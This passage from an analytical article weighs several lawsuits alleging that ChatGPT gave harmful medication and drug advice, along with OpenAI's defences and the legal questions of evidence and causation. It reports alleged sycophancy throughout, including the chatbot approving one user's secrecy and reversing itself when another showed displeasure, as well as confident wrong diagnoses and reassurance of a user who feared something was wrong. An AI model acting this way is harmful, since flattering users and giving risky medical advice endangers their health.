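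Sycophancy fits ChatGPT's approval of Wan's secrecy. It also fits Nelson's case, because his parents allege that ChatGPT quickly reversed its position when he expressed even mild displeasure. It cannot fully explain Winters's case, and a confident wrong diagnosis explains more of it. When Winters pointed out that ChatGPT had first discouraged medication and was now recommending it, ChatGPT admitted the contradiction and then defended both positions. It also kept reassuring him even though he openly feared that something was wrong.

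Heavy use is another similarity. Nelson was sending about 1,400 messages a month before he died, and Wan averaged more than 1,500 a week in 2025. Rosenthal's use reportedly grew as well, but no count is public. These numbers fit the theory that long use weakens safeguards, but heavy use also gives ChatGPT many more chances to make a mistake.

The injuries are very different. The other three cases have physical evidence of what happened in the body (a toxicology report, a lung scan and a post-mortem drug level), even where the cause is disputed. A psychiatric crisis leaves less physical evidence, so Rosenthal will depend more on doctors' notes and the dates of his messages. But unlike Nelson and Wan, he can testify about why he acted as he did.

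### OpenAI's answer about old versions

In a statement on Nelson's case, OpenAI called it heartbreaking and said the chats took place on "an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available". The company also said that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care and that it had kept improving the chatbot's responses in sensitive situations. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri made the same point about the older version in Wan's case.

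The statement is accurate, but it is weaker in Wan's case because OpenAI was still offering GPT-4o, by then an old version, when she used it. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about a day after she is thought to have died.

In Winters's case, OpenAI made a different argument. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*, the company said that ChatGPT should never replace medical care and that treating chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions" oversimplifies the issue. This argument about causation is the stronger of the two, because Winters had been frustrated with doctors since 2022, long before he opened ChatGPT, and Wan had her own reasons for wanting to stop lamotrigine.

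Withdrawing a product does not cancel liability for injuries it has already caused, but it matters more to what a court should order now. Nelson's parents and Winters both want OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT Health until independent reviewers find it safe, and a judge would hesitate to order that on the basis of faults in a retired model.

The plaintiffs answer that the underlying problem remains. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* argues that ChatGPT Health is likely to carry similar risks because "nothing has shifted in OpenAI's business practices". Winters' complaint says ChatGPT Health is built on GPT-4o's foundational architecture but cites no source. Even if this is true, a later model can share GPT-4o's architecture and behave quite differently after new training. Both complaints also cite the finding that ChatGPT Health missed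 over half of emergencies, though that finding has a narrow basis.

OpenAI told The New York Times that ChatGPT's current safeguards are designed to "identify distress", handle harmful requests safely and guide people to help. But Wan reportedly wanted to sound fluent in interviews, and her request for a taper may have shown no distress. To support its claim of better safeguards, OpenAI would need to show that newer models recognise the medical danger in the request itself.

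OpenAI could give Rosenthal the same reply about old versions, because it has since retired both models he is most likely to have used. The retirement might also be evidence against the company. California's Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from using later safety measures to prove negligence, but the state's Supreme Court has allowed such evidence in strict product liability cases. OpenAI would probably argue that it retired the model because it was outdated, not because it was dangerous.

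### What several lawsuits can show

Lawsuits are a poor sample of ChatGPT's health conversations. People sue when something has gone badly wrong, so court files leave out people ChatGPT helped, such as those it persuaded to call an ambulance. They also leave out many people who were harmed but never connected the harm with the chatbot or could not find a lawyer.

The number of lawsuits therefore doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails. Winters' complaint cites an OpenAI figure of more than 230 million people a week using ChatGPT for medical advice. If one in a million of them acted on seriously harmful advice each week, that would be about 230 people a week, or nearly 12,000 a year. That rate is hypothetical, and four lawsuits are compatible with it or with one a hundred times lower. Even a very safe product would produce some terrible cases at this scale, which is a reason for caution about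 calling the lawsuits a "pattern".

The suits are also not fully independent of one another, because some share lawyers. The Tech Justice Law Project (also called Tech Justice Law) and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent both Nelson's parents and Winters. In November 2025 the two organisations filed seven other suits over suicides and delusions linked to GPT-4o. Lawyers who have a working theory will look for facts that fit it and will attract clients whose experience fits.

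Winters' complaint appears to reuse text from other cases. It refers to a "fatal injury" in California, although he survived and lives in Florida. Part of its design claim is that GPT-4o encouraged "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", which has little to do with a missed blood clot. When two complaints from these lawyers both describe ChatGPT as sycophantic, manipulative and built for engagement, the repetition mostly reflects how the lawyers write. The quoted chats are different because they contain details specific to one person, such as the photograph Winters sent from his floor to ask how he could get back to his chair.

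Wan's case offers some independent support. Schenk Law Firm, which published her complaint, is not among the firms named for Nelson or Winters, and The New York Times quoted her chats in its own reporting. Her parents sued after the other cases had received wide coverage, so their lawyers could have borrowed the legal theory from those cases, though not the messages.

If the logs are authentic, the three cases show that GPT-4o gave risky, personal drug or treatment advice to more than one user, over months and in two languages. In its reported statements, OpenAI does not deny that the chats took place, and its reply about Nelson refers to "these interactions". A press statement is not an admission in court, though, and OpenAI may still argue that the excerpts leave out important context.

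The three lawsuits make Rosenthal's account more believable if he was using GPT-4o, but they support it much less if GPT-5 wrote the answers, because none of the plaintiffs blames GPT-5. California courts can admit evidence of similar incidents to show that a product was dangerous if the circumstances are sufficiently alike. A judge might find Wan's taper similar enough to Rosenthal's decision to stop his mood stabiliser, but not Nelson's questions about getting high.

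The suits are weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew at the time. Nelson died on May 31, 2025, and Rosenthal began using ChatGPT in June, but according to Dupré the press first reported Nelson's death in January 2026. Winters sued in July 2026, and Wan's taper began after the period Rosenthal describes. OpenAI could have learned from Nelson's or Winters' conversations in time to change what ChatGPT told Rosenthal only if its own systems flagged them in 2025.
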